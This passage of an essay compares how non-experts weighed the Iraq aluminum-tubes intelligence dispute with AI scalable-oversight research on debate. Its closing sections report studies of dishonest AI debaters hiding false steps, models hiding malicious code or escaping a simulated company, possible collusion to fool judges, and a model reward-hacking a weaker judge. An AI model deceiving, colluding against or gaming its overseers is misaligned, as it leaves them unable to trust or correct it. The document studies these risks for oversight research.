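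The remaining evidence was weak. According to the *Case Study*, DOE conceded that nothing showed the magnets Iraq wanted were for a nuclear program, and there was no evidence that Iraq had obtained the equipment it was seeking. The NIE also claimed that many of the staff for a new magnet plant had worked on centrifuges, but they had actually worked on electromagnetic enrichment. DOE also relied on the reports about African uranium, reasoning that any secret attempt to buy it would be a significant sign of Iraq's intentions, which is true only if the attempt took place.

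The commission called DOE's stance "a flawed analytical position". A former senior intelligence officer told the commission in November 2004 that the position had "made sense politically but not substantively". The DOE analyst who admitted that the department had not wanted to deny reconstitution before the war also denied any political pressure. He may have been right on both points, since the department could have seen which answer would be unwelcome without being told.

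His admission doesn't prove that DOE said something it didn't believe. The department had made much the same argument in its 22 July 2002 paper, before Cheney's first big speech on the subject and before anyone had requested the NIE. It had also underestimated Iraq in 1990 and had reason to fear doing so again. Most likely, DOE half believed the conclusion, set a low standard of proof for it, and was relieved not to have to oppose it.

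DOE's reluctance changed how the dispute looked from outside. The four agencies that analyzed evidence from every kind of source were evenly split on the tubes, but they split three to one on whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, because DOE agreed that it was. If DOE had sided with INR, they would have split evenly on both questions, and the administration could not later have cited the government's nuclear experts in its defense.

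### Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia joined the invasion, so their leaders had similar reasons to want strong evidence, but their agencies were more careful about the tubes than the NIE's majority.

The British government acknowledged in its public dossier of 24 September 2002 that nothing definitive tied the tubes to a nuclear program, as its Joint Intelligence Committee had noted. Ten days later, Tenet's white paper told Americans that most intelligence specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges. Lord Butler's official review of 2004 found that the British committee had been properly cautious in its own assessments, but criticized the dossier for leaving out how much re-engineering the tubes would have needed, which made a nuclear purpose look more likely.

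So a government could want a war and still admit publicly that the evidence about the tubes was inconclusive. Britain's reasons for doing so are less clear. Its reviewers may have been better at handling a dispute they couldn't settle. But Britain may have had better advice, because it was a partner in Urenco, whose engineers had built aluminum centrifuges. It also had less need of the tubes as evidence, because it was relying on its own claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

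Australia is the best example of people who could not tell which experts were right. The views of its Office of National Assessments, which advises the prime minister, were "inconsistent and changeable", according to a description quoted in the *Case Study*. Australian officials had heard the CIA's briefing first and their own scientists' doubts later. One would expect honest reviewers without the training to decide to waver as they heard from new experts. Philip Flood, who led an Australian government inquiry in 2004, found no evidence that politicians had influenced the assessments. By comparison, the CIA's position hardened during 2002, although the agency had learned little new about the tubes.

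### When a small chance is enough

On 7 October 2002 President Bush said that America could not wait for a "smoking gun" that "could come in the form of a mushroom cloud". This argument relies on one mistake being much worse than the other. If Iraq was building a bomb, ignoring it might lead to the destruction of a city. If Iraq was building rockets, stopping the tubes would do very little harm. On this view, it can be right to act against a centrifuge program even if the tubes are probably for rockets.

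The argument is sound, and simple arithmetic shows how far it goes. Let p be the probability that the tubes are for centrifuges. Let M be how much worse it is to do nothing than to act if they are, and F how much worse it is to act than to do nothing if they are not. Acting is better on average when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M).

If missing a program would be 50 times as bad as acting needlessly, a probability above 1/51, or about 2 percent, is enough to justify acting. The threshold depends on the action, and is higher for actions that would do more harm if they proved needless. The table compares three actions, using invented ratios, for a reviewer who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the tubes are for centrifuges.

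| Action | M compared with F | Probability needed | At 20% | At 56% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seize the shipment | 50 to 1 | 2% | Act | Act |
| Demand inspections | 10 to 1 | 9% | Act | Act |
| Invade | 2 to 1 | 33% | Don't act | Act |

On these numbers, seizing the tubes in Jordan and sending inspectors back were both right, even if DOE's view of the tubes was correct. Iraq was forbidden to import the tubes for either purpose, so seizing them by mistake did little harm. The same 20 percent chance doesn't justify an invasion, because a mistaken invasion would do a great deal of harm.

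The last column shows what happens when analysts build the harm of being wrong into the probability. Suppose an analyst believes there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the tubes are for centrifuges, but thinks that missing a bomb program would be five times as bad as a false alarm. To be safe, the analyst multiplies the odds by five, which makes them 5 to 4, or 56 percent, and reports that the tubes are probably for centrifuges. The president then weighs the danger of a missed program again when deciding whether to invade. Counting that danger twice turns a decision against invading into a decision to invade.

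The inflated figure also misleads readers whose decisions the analyst never considered. A customs officer, a senator and a general face different consequences, so each needs the unadjusted probability. An analyst who raises it in effect makes their decisions for them, without telling them or knowing what they stand to lose.

Analysts can meet their duty to warn by saying that a centrifuge program is unlikely but would be very serious if it existed. A busy reader may ignore a danger described as unlikely, but a cautious leader would need no other reason to stop a shipment. The NIE's majority wrote instead that the tubes were part of "compelling evidence" of a revived program. Bush likewise said that the country faced "clear evidence of peril" before making his remark about the smoking gun. That remark was an argument for acting without proof, which he would not have needed if the evidence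 had been clear.

When one mistake would do much more harm than the other, leaders also have reason to look for easy ways to reduce the uncertainty before taking a drastic step. Inspections did reduce it, and by March 2003 the IAEA had found no sign that the tubes were for anything but rockets. A leader who still favored war because missing a bomb program would be so terrible had to use the lower probability that the inspectors' findings supported.

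## Procedures for settling a technical dispute before non-specialists

A good procedure can help people who can't judge a technical dispute themselves, because they can still require both sides to answer each other. Requiring a step also makes it harder to skip for people who would rather not hear the answer. In 2002 the US government already had a procedure for disputes like the one over the tubes, but never finished using it.

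### The committee that gave no ruling

The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee (JAEIC) brought together nuclear experts from across the federal government. According to Barstow and colleagues, officials had relied on it for half a century to resolve disputes about nuclear intelligence, and it had assessed the Iraqi threat in 1989, 1997 and 1999. On a standing panel like this, specialists from each agency argue over the same documents and report either a joint judgment or the exact point on which they still differ. Policymakers need little technical knowledge to use the panel, because they have to trust it but don't have to choose between the CIA and DOE themselves.

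Accounts of what the committee did in 2002 conflict. In a January 2005 letter, the committee told the WMD Commission that it had offered to call the agencies together in the spring of 2002 and again in the summer. It said no meeting took place because the CIA told the committee's staff in early August that the agency was not ready to discuss its position. The CIA said that it had proposed in August that the committee assess the tubes, but that Congress asked for the NIE before the work was done.

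CIA officials told Barstow and colleagues that their agency had first asked for the committee's help, in July, but some DOE officials said the CIA had opposed the committee's involvement. By the newspaper's account, more than a dozen experts from both sides attended a formal session in early August. Officials postponed a second meeting planned for later that month, and a third, set for early September, never happened.

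These accounts may be compatible. The experts could have met in August and heard the CIA say it wasn't ready, and the committee might not have counted that as the meeting it had offered. Either way, the committee issued no judgment, and a US official told Albright that it never evaluated the tubes. Once Congress requested the NIE, the agencies said they could not staff both efforts. After the NIE came out, the committee saw no reason to meet because the estimate had already set out each agency's position.

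If the CIA did say it wasn't ready, the excuse was poor. It had held its view of the tubes for 16 months and had published a page of reasons on 1 August. The WMD Commission cites CIA talking points, prepared for a meeting of senior officials on 28 August, that described the tubes as "destined for a gas centrifuge program". The agency was apparently willing to give its conclusion to the president's top advisers before defending it to other experts. Its one-day review by contractors was no substitute for that defense, even though the commission's notes indicate that DOE also briefed the contractors.

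The WMD Commission was unsure whether the committee could have reached a consensus. Every agency accepted that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and nuclear experts could not tell from their expertise what Iraq meant to do with them. The CIA's weakest claim was about rockets, which were outside the committee's field of nuclear technology. Because a DOE expert chaired the committee that year, the CIA might also have dismissed an unfavorable ruling as merely DOE's opinion.

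Even so, a meeting just to exchange documents would have been useful. If the committee had invited the Army's rocket analysts, they could have learned the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket before the NIE cited them as authorities. The CIA would have had to say which centrifuge it thought Iraq was building. But there is little evidence about how often the committee's rulings were right, and the agencies were still surprised in 1991 despite its 1989 assessment of Iraq.

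### Heuer's matrix

A reviewer with no committee to turn to can ask analysts to lay out their reasoning in a standard form. Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, described the best-known one, analysis of competing hypotheses, in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst works through these steps:

1. List all the reasonable explanations.
2. List the evidence, including things one would expect to see but hasn't.
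3. Draw a table and mark whether each item fits each explanation.
4. Set aside items that fit every explanation equally well, and reconsider the list of explanations.
5. Prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most in its favor.
6. Check how far the result depends on a few items that could be wrong or deceptive.
7. Report how all the explanations stand, and say what future discovery would change the conclusion.

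The fifth step is the most important because people tend to collect support for the explanation they already favor, and much of that support would fit rival explanations just as well. The matrix below compares three explanations for the tubes, using evidence the agencies had by September 2002. The third is that Iraq wanted rockets but planned to divert some tubes to centrifuges.

| Evidence | Centrifuges | Rockets | Rockets, some diverted |
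|---|---|---|---|
| The alloy is strong enough for a rotor | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Iraq bought through middlemen | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Tolerances are tighter than a rocket needs but looser than a rotor needs | Against | Against | Against |
| Size and declared alloy match Iraq's old rocket tubes | Against | Fits | Fits |
| Iraq wanted a coating that rotors don't need | Against | Fits | Fits |
| No known orders for bearings or end caps | Against | Fits | Fits |

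The first three rows don't help anyone choose between centrifuges and rockets, although the NIE's majority relied on all three subjects. The other three count against centrifuges but not rockets. A generalist could have followed this without knowing how a centrifuge works, if someone had supplied the row about the old rocket tubes.

But the CIA had an answer for each of the last three rows. It called the rocket explanation a cover story, thought Iraqi officials believed that rotors needed a coating, and attributed gaps in the intelligence partly to Iraq's skill at hiding things. An analyst who accepted all of this would write "Fits" in three more cells, and the case against centrifuges would disappear. The matrix can't prevent that, but it does show the reviewer that the centrifuge explanation depends on three separate claims, each of which someone could check.

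The method also gives every row equal weight, so a decisive match counts no more than a slightly odd coating, and an analyst can tilt the result by splitting one piece of evidence into several rows. It leaves the second and third explanations tied.

Controlled trials of the method have been discouraging. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a problem whose correct probabilities the researchers knew. The analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. Evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

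*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) had found that analysts who used the method were better at judging which information was useful but slightly worse at estimating probabilities. Simple statistics helped much more. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging across analysts, cut the average error by 61 percent.

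Martha Whitesmith's 2019 experiment with an intelligence scenario found that the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people received the evidence. A larger follow-up by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (2020), found that the method didn't improve accuracy or help people deal with correlated evidence. The failure with correlated evidence matters in the tubes case because so many papers repeated one analysis.

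An older study is slightly more encouraging for generalists. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) found that the method did reduce bias, but only among people without experience in intelligence analysis. The study had only 24 participants, so I would not rely heavily on it.

Participants in such experiments also usually receive all the evidence they need, whereas the CIA's chart of rotors left out the rocket tubes, an omission that mattered a great deal in 2002. A blank column headed "Rockets" could plausibly have prompted someone to ask for the missing measurements, but the experiments did not test this.

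### A court for facts

In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution where scientists who disagreed about a public question would have to confront each other in front of neutral judges. A presidential advisory task force worked out the details of this "science court" in 1976. Each side would appoint a scientist as its advocate and list the factual claims it relied on. The other side would accept or challenge each claim, and a mediator would try to narrow the differences. The advocates would then argue over the remaining claims and cross-examine each other. The judges would be scientists from neighboring fields with no stake in the dispute, and they would rule only on the facts, leaving policy to elected officials.

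The tubes would have suited this format fairly well. In July 2001 the CIA wrote that their dimensions matched those of Zippe's centrifuge. DOE would have challenged that claim at once, and the judges could have rejected it by comparing the measurements, which takes little engineering knowledge. They would have rejected the claim that rockets did not need such strong aluminum about as quickly. The judges could then have spent their time on gas flow and bearings, where they would have been more useful. They could have said what the tubes were suited to, but not what Iraq intended or whether a small chance of a centrifuge program justified a war.

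Nobody knows how well a science court would work, because the federal government never set one up. Minnesota's governor offered one in the late 1970s to settle a fight over a high-voltage power line, but the two sides never agreed on terms. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin objected that such disputes are often about values, which a ruling on the facts would not settle. Cross-examination also favors the side with the better advocate, which might have hurt DOE. Its representative reportedly could not explain its case to the board that approved the NIE. AI debate has the same general form, with AI systems as the advocates.

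American courts already use two procedures for handling experts, and there is more evidence about them. The first is screening. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a federal judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear about it. The judge may ask whether the method is testable and has been tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether the field accepts it. Since December 2023 the federal rule has explicitly required whoever offers the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the standard.

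The CIA would have struggled to answer these questions. Most centrifuge experts who looked at its theory rejected it, and the agency had declared the tubes unsuitable for rockets without comparing them with the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court said that judges may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great, and the gap in the CIA's argument looks too great.

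A court can dismiss a weak claim, but an intelligence agency may have to warn about a danger even when the evidence is weak. Strict screening of experts would also have kept out many justified warnings. And screening doesn't help when both experts pass, as they would have on the narrower question of whether the tubes could spin as centrifuge rotors.

Gatekeeping is also difficult for a generalist. In *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges, who strongly supported the gatekeeping role. Only 5 percent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and only 4 percent showed a clear understanding of error rates. A national security adviser would probably not have done much better.

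The second procedure lets the judge appoint an expert whom neither side has hired. A federal judge did this in the 1990s for lawsuits over silicone breast implants, and the panel of four scientists found no good evidence that the implants caused the systemic diseases at issue. Judges seldom use the power. Cecil and Willging reported in *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993) that only about one in five federal judges had ever appointed an expert, and that outcomes almost always agreed with the appointee's testimony. Because of that agreement, the main objection to the practice is that whoever chooses the expert may in effect decide the case.

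Choosing rocket experts would have been easy, though, because the Defense Department employed engineers who designed rockets and had no known stake in the argument. The CIA consulted them in January 2003, but to support a case it had already made. A neutral reviewer could have asked them the same question a year earlier. Choosing centrifuge experts would have been harder, because almost everyone with the right experience had already taken a side.

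### Going to look

Inspectors can sometimes avoid having to choose between experts by visiting a site where they would find different things depending on which explanation is right. If Iraq wanted the tubes for rockets, there should have been a rocket factory, a shortage of good tubes, and some record of why the tolerances had changed. A generalist can understand evidence like this. But inspectors need access, which in Iraq took a Security Council resolution and the threat of an invasion.

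On 25 November 2002, two days before inspections resumed, NGIC issued a paper titled *Iraq: Specialty Aluminum Tubes Are an Exercise in Deception*. The WMD Commission cites the paper in its notes.

The IAEA's inspectors found 13,000 finished rockets at the Nasser works. They also found a reason for the new order, since Iraqi staff said they would run out of uncorroded tubes in 12 to 18 months. An engineer told the inspectors that his ministry had ordered improvements to the rocket without major changes to its design. Iraq already had the other parts, so he could improve only the tolerances.

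The paperwork supported him, since each change in the tolerances matched a request to suppliers. Iraq could have forged papers in its own files but could hardly have altered requests that foreign companies had already received.

The Washington Post (2003) reported that by late January the inspectors were increasingly confident that Iraq had never meant the tubes for enriching uranium. The CIA tried to change their minds. *Depiction of Threat Outgrew Supporting Evidence* (Gellman and Pincus, 2003) describes how the WINPAC analyst Joe arrived in Vienna on 22 January with 40 classified slides and told the inspectors they were making a serious mistake.

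The IAEA gave the Security Council its conclusion on 7 March, 100 days after inspections resumed. The agencies had argued for 19 months before inspections resumed without settling the question. The inspectors found an ordinary explanation for the tolerances, which by then were the CIA's best argument. They could not completely rule out a centrifuge, because they thought Iraq could adapt the tubes with years of research and development, and a working rocket factory didn't prove that every new tube would have gone there.

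The evidence from the rocket factory did not change the CIA's position. In a memorandum of 26 December 2002, cited by the WMD Commission, the agency had told senior officials that Iraq's talk of rockets might be "subterfuge", because newspapers had already reported the American disagreement. On 1 February 2003 it told them that Iraq had established a cover story. The factory evidence was unlikely to persuade analysts who expected Iraq to stage it.

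Heuer's last step might have helped here. Before the inspectors left for Baghdad, a reviewer could have asked the CIA to write down what the inspectors would find at Nasser if the tubes were for centrifuges, and what finding would change the agency's mind. There is no sign that anyone did. Without written answers, the agency could explain away whatever the inspectors found.

Inspection has the best record of the four procedures in this case. In 1991 inspectors uncovered a nuclear program that the intelligence agencies had underestimated, and in 2003 they found no sign of the one that most of the agencies believed existed. The CIA was slow to accept the 2003 finding. The WMD Commission found that CIA analysts had drafted a reassessment of the tubes in the summer of 2004, more than a year after the invasion, and that managers were still reviewing it late that year.

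### The rules written afterward

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004, mainly in response to the September 11 attacks. It created a Director of National Intelligence, separate from the head of the CIA, so the official who oversees disputes among the agencies no longer runs one of them. The act also requires the director to assign someone to ensure that agencies consider alternative explanations, and to set up reviews of the quality and objectivity of finished analysis.

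The WMD Commission wanted all analysts to make a habit of challenging prevailing views. It warned that an office responsible for all dissent would lose credibility and develop its own biases, and preferred to assign devil's advocates case by case. It also wanted papers to cite their sources, with an electronic warning whenever a report they relied on was corrected or withdrawn. Lawyers had used a similar system for decades. In the tubes dispute, the proposed system could have flagged every paper that cited the January 2003 spin tests once the CIA issued its corrections.

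The new director's office turned many of these ideas into rules. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007, rewritten in 2015 and slightly amended in 2022, sets nine standards for analysts. These include describing how good their sources are, separating evidence from assumptions, considering alternatives, and explaining why a judgment has changed or stayed the same. The last of these would have required the CIA to explain why its judgment changed in 2002. In March it wrote only that Iraq "may be trying" to rebuild its centrifuge program, but in August it wrote that Iraq "has begun" to do so.

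The directive also assigns numerical ranges to words of probability. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent. On that scale, when DOE called centrifuge use "credible but unlikely", it would have left a substantial chance that the CIA was right. Wintle and colleagues tested the scale on 924 people in *Verbal Probabilities* (2019). When readers saw only the words, their interpretations matched the official ranges 32 percent of the time. Printing the numbers in brackets beside the words raised this to 66 percent, but putting them in a separate table helped little.

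National estimates also changed after 2002, when the NIE's key judgments reported DOE's view of the tubes without its technical reasons. By 2007, their introductions said that the agencies now had to assess the credibility of the sources behind the main judgments, and that the key judgments would display disagreements prominently and explain the reasons for them. In that year's estimate on Iran, the agencies judged with high confidence that the country had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003. The published key judgments added that DOE and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the whole program, because of gaps in the intelligence.

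It is much less clear whether the standards have made analysis more accurate. Even measuring compliance is difficult. For *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci and colleagues had 15 trained raters score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using criteria based on the directive. Individual raters agreed poorly, but averages across several raters were reliable, and the researchers recommended using at least three for each report. A reliable score for good practice is not evidence that a report's conclusions are right, however, and I know of no study comparing the accuracy of estimates before and after the reforms that settles the question.

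The reforms also did more to improve the reporting of disagreements than to resolve them. In an August 2021 public summary on the origins of COVID-19, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favored natural exposure to an infected animal with low confidence, one agency favored a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and three could not decide. The summary gave reasons for each position but did not name the agencies, so readers could not tell which ones had the relevant scientists.

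## Experiments in which weaker judges choose between stronger AI advocates

AI researchers can run something like the tubes dispute hundreds of times, whereas nobody can rerun the original with a science court to see whether the answer improves. The researchers take questions whose answers they know, have stronger AI systems argue about them before a judge with less knowledge or ability, and count how often the judge is right.

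Researchers run these experiments because of how companies train AI models. People or other models rate a model's answers, and the model learns to give answers that earn high ratings. If the raters can't tell correct answers from ones that only look correct, the model may learn to give answers that only look correct. Researchers call the problem of supervising a system more knowledgeable or capable than its supervisor "scalable oversight". The supervisor is in much the same position as a generalist reviewer reading a paper on centrifuges.

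One proposed solution is AI debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. The usual control is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Experimenters normally assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, without telling the judge when. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most people who use AI are in a consultancy, because they are deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

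### Pixels and hidden stories

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) made the original proposal in *AI safety via debate*. Their theoretical argument can be illustrated with chess. A beginner can't work out whether White can force a win from a given position, because there are too many possible continuations. But if two perfect players play one game from that position, the beginner only has to see who wins. They proved that, with perfect play on both sides, a judge with limited computing power can settle a class of problems believed to be far larger than the class it could settle by checking a single written proof.

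In their much simpler experiment, the judge was a program that guessed a handwritten digit from six pixels of its image. Two debaters, who could see the whole image, chose which pixels to reveal. They could mislead the judge by their choice of pixels but couldn't falsify them. The program was right 59.4 percent of the time without debate and 88.9 percent with it.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate with human advocates and judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges chose between two answers to a hard question about a science fiction story they hadn't read. The advocates, mostly students from New York University's debate team, had the story and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser. In about half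 of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser.

When GPT-4 replaced the students, debate did no better than consultancy, partly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of stories with stronger AI advocates, and debate clearly helped both human and AI judges.

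| Year and advocates | Judge | Hidden from the judge | Without advocates | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, AI | Image classifier | All but six pixels | 59.4% | Not tested | 88.9% |
| 2023, people | People | The story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| 2023, GPT-4 | People | The story | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| 2024, GPT-4 Turbo | People | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| 2024, GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | The story | 48% | 54% | 76% |

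Khan and colleagues also made the advocates more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince. In debates this made the judges more accurate, because the advocates improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. In consultancies, where judges hear only one advocate, it made them less accurate. A reviewer in that position therefore has reason to worry when the advocate becomes more persuasive.

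In all these experiments the judge lacked a text or an image that the advocates had, so debate may have helped mainly by bringing out the missing evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using AI models as judges on nine sets of questions. Debate beat consultancy throughout. When judges couldn't see a source text, all but the weakest also did better with debate than unaided, but giving judges the text worked better still. On questions in mathematics, science and logic where nothing was hidden, debate helped weaker judges a little or not at all, and the weakest judge did better without it.

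The same researchers read 12 logic-puzzle debates that their strongest judge had got wrong, and found that the judge had made a logical error of its own in 11 of them. The honest debater had often already pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but that isn't enough for a judge that can't follow the logic.

In another version of the experiment, the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges were about as convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right. This version is closer to the tubes case than the usual one, since the WINPAC analyst seems to have believed what he argued.

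### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debate works in theory because an honest debater can point to the false step in a dishonest argument. Beth Barnes explained in 2020 that this can fail when a dishonest debater breaks a claim into many smaller claims, at least one of which is false. The opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither the opponent nor the judge can tell which smaller claim is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem, and it came up in real debates before anyone had a theory of it.

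Suppose an advocate rests a conclusion on 20 claims, one of which is false. The opponent can challenge one claim, which the judge then checks. An opponent who can't tell which claim is false has to pick at random, so the dishonest advocate wins 19 debates out of 20 on average.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed changing the opponent's job in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, still breaks the conclusion into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only gives each claim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then has to pick a claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

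In the example, the estimator can give each of the 20 claims a 95 percent probability. If the claims were independent, they would all be true only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰), so the conclusion is poorly supported. A prover who doesn't know which claim is false can't reliably show that any of the estimates is wrong. The dishonest prover therefore loses on average, and the estimator needs only about as much computing power as the prover.

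But a correct argument can fail in the same way. An honest prover whose conclusion requires all 20 uncertain claims to be true will also lose unless it can prove each one. The guarantee for honest provers covers only stable arguments, in which slight changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust unstable arguments anyway, which seems right for most questions about the world but not for long mathematical proofs.

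The first version of the main theorem relied on a faulty definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and became coauthors in the July 2026 version. The theorem is about idealized debaters, so whether trained AI systems would behave this way is still an open question.

### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

In most of these experiments, the gap between judge and advocates was fixed. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, varied it. They had AI models of different strengths play four games, in each of which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess, in which the overseer's chance of winning is

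p = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − overseer's score) / 400)).

An overseer whose score in the game is 400 points lower than its opponent's should win one time in eleven. But a model's general ability and its skill at a particular game can grow at different rates. In debates on trick questions, more capable models were better judges but not much better at misleading a judge. In a game about hiding malicious code in a program, general ability helped the attackers much more than the inspectors.

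They then asked whether a chain of overseers would do better than one. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which, if it passes, checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 80 percent of the time succeed together only 64 percent of the time. When the final system was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they estimated these chances of success with the best number of steps:

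- Debate: 51.7 percent
- Mafia, a party game about spotting a liar: 13.5 percent
- Finding hidden malicious code: 10.0 percent
- Stopping a simulated AI from escaping its company: 9.4 percent

The chances were lower still for stronger systems. Debate's lead may also be partly due to the format. The debates followed the 2024 design, in which the judge chooses between two answers, so a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. Engels and colleagues also note that their setup assumes the debaters oppose each other, and that two advanced systems might instead cooperate to fool the judge.

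Even so, the differences between the games matter more than the exact percentages. They suggest that how fast oversight weakens depends on the task, so a good result in debate is weak evidence about whether a weaker model can inspect a stronger one's code.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Unlike most policymakers in 2002, the people reading about science fiction stories had no prior opinion about the answer. Two more recent experiments come closer to the policymakers' situation.

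In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with different views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it before and after hearing from AI advocates. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. Accuracy fell slightly after consultancy, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Consultancy also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief, for example that such aircraft had never existed. Participants then either read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or took part in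 a consultancy. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent with consultancy.

The improvement is statistically significant, but the debate group's final accuracy isn't impressive. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, 53 of whom were right after the debate. If all 92 had guessed, there would have been about a one in eleven chance of at least 53 being right. The debate group also started well below 50 percent, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. The safest reading is that debate moved some people away from mistaken beliefs but left many others wrong.

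Judges' confidence helped somewhat to show which judgments to trust. In the debates with human judges, accuracy was 61 percent overall and 75 percent for judgments made with at least 85 percent confidence, which were only 28 percent of the total. Khan and colleagues had found the same pattern with higher accuracy. Their human judges were right 94 percent of the time on the two-thirds of questions where they were at least 75 percent confident. An overseer who is allowed to decline to judge when unsure, as the State Department's bureau declined to guess when Iraq might have a bomb, should make fewer mistakes.

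Carro and colleagues also combined the judgments of people who had read the same debate. A vote that gave more weight to confident judges raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy.

Discussion sometimes made AI judges less accurate. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent, mostly because panels that began with a correct majority were persuaded to abandon it. In panels of seven copies that didn't have to agree, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5 percent of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority switched to the right answer only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed: judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 11.1 percent of the time, and those in a mistaken minority switched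 to the right one 27.8 percent of the time. Copies of one model are barely independent, so their agreement deserves little weight.

Debate had mixed effects on single AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent when the researchers hadn't given it a mistaken belief beforehand. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that could be due to chance. A company that replaces human judges with cheaper AI ones therefore can't assume that debate will help the AI judges as much as it helped the human ones.

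### When a critic is worth hearing

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied why debate had succeeded in some experiments and failed in others. They hid no information from the judge and did not assign sides to the debaters. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A second copy of that model said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct.

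The study tested five pairings of strong and weak models. In three, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said.

In one failed pairing, when the judge heard only the proposer, it worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of the cases it decided correctly. When it also heard a critic, that share fell to 16 to 31 percent, and the judge began to summarize the disagreement instead of testing it. DIA's analysts made a similar mistake when they repeated WINPAC's claim about the alloy in Zippe's rotors.

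Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and neither condition held in the two unsuccessful ones, so it isn't clear which condition mattered more. It is still sensible for an overseer to test a critic on questions with known answers before relying on it, to find out whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge will check the critic's claims.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals changed very few verdicts. This counts somewhat against Goldman's suggestion that a novice can learn from how well experts answer each other. But these judges could test a solution directly, so they needed that kind of evidence less. When people judged debates about stories in 2023, a quarter of the mistakes were made by judges who had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

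Weak judges may do better if the advocates stop competing. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step and presented the judge with the result. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3 percent on average but made two stronger judges do slightly worse. The method resembles what a standing panel of specialists is supposed to do, and it has the same risk. If both advisers make the same mistake, the judge sees only that they agree.

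All these experiments used models without further training. The larger hope is to train models through debate so that they learn that false claims aren't rewarded. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge that rewarded it. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, because it was learning to fool the judge. When a critic was included in training, the judge stayed accurate for much longer.

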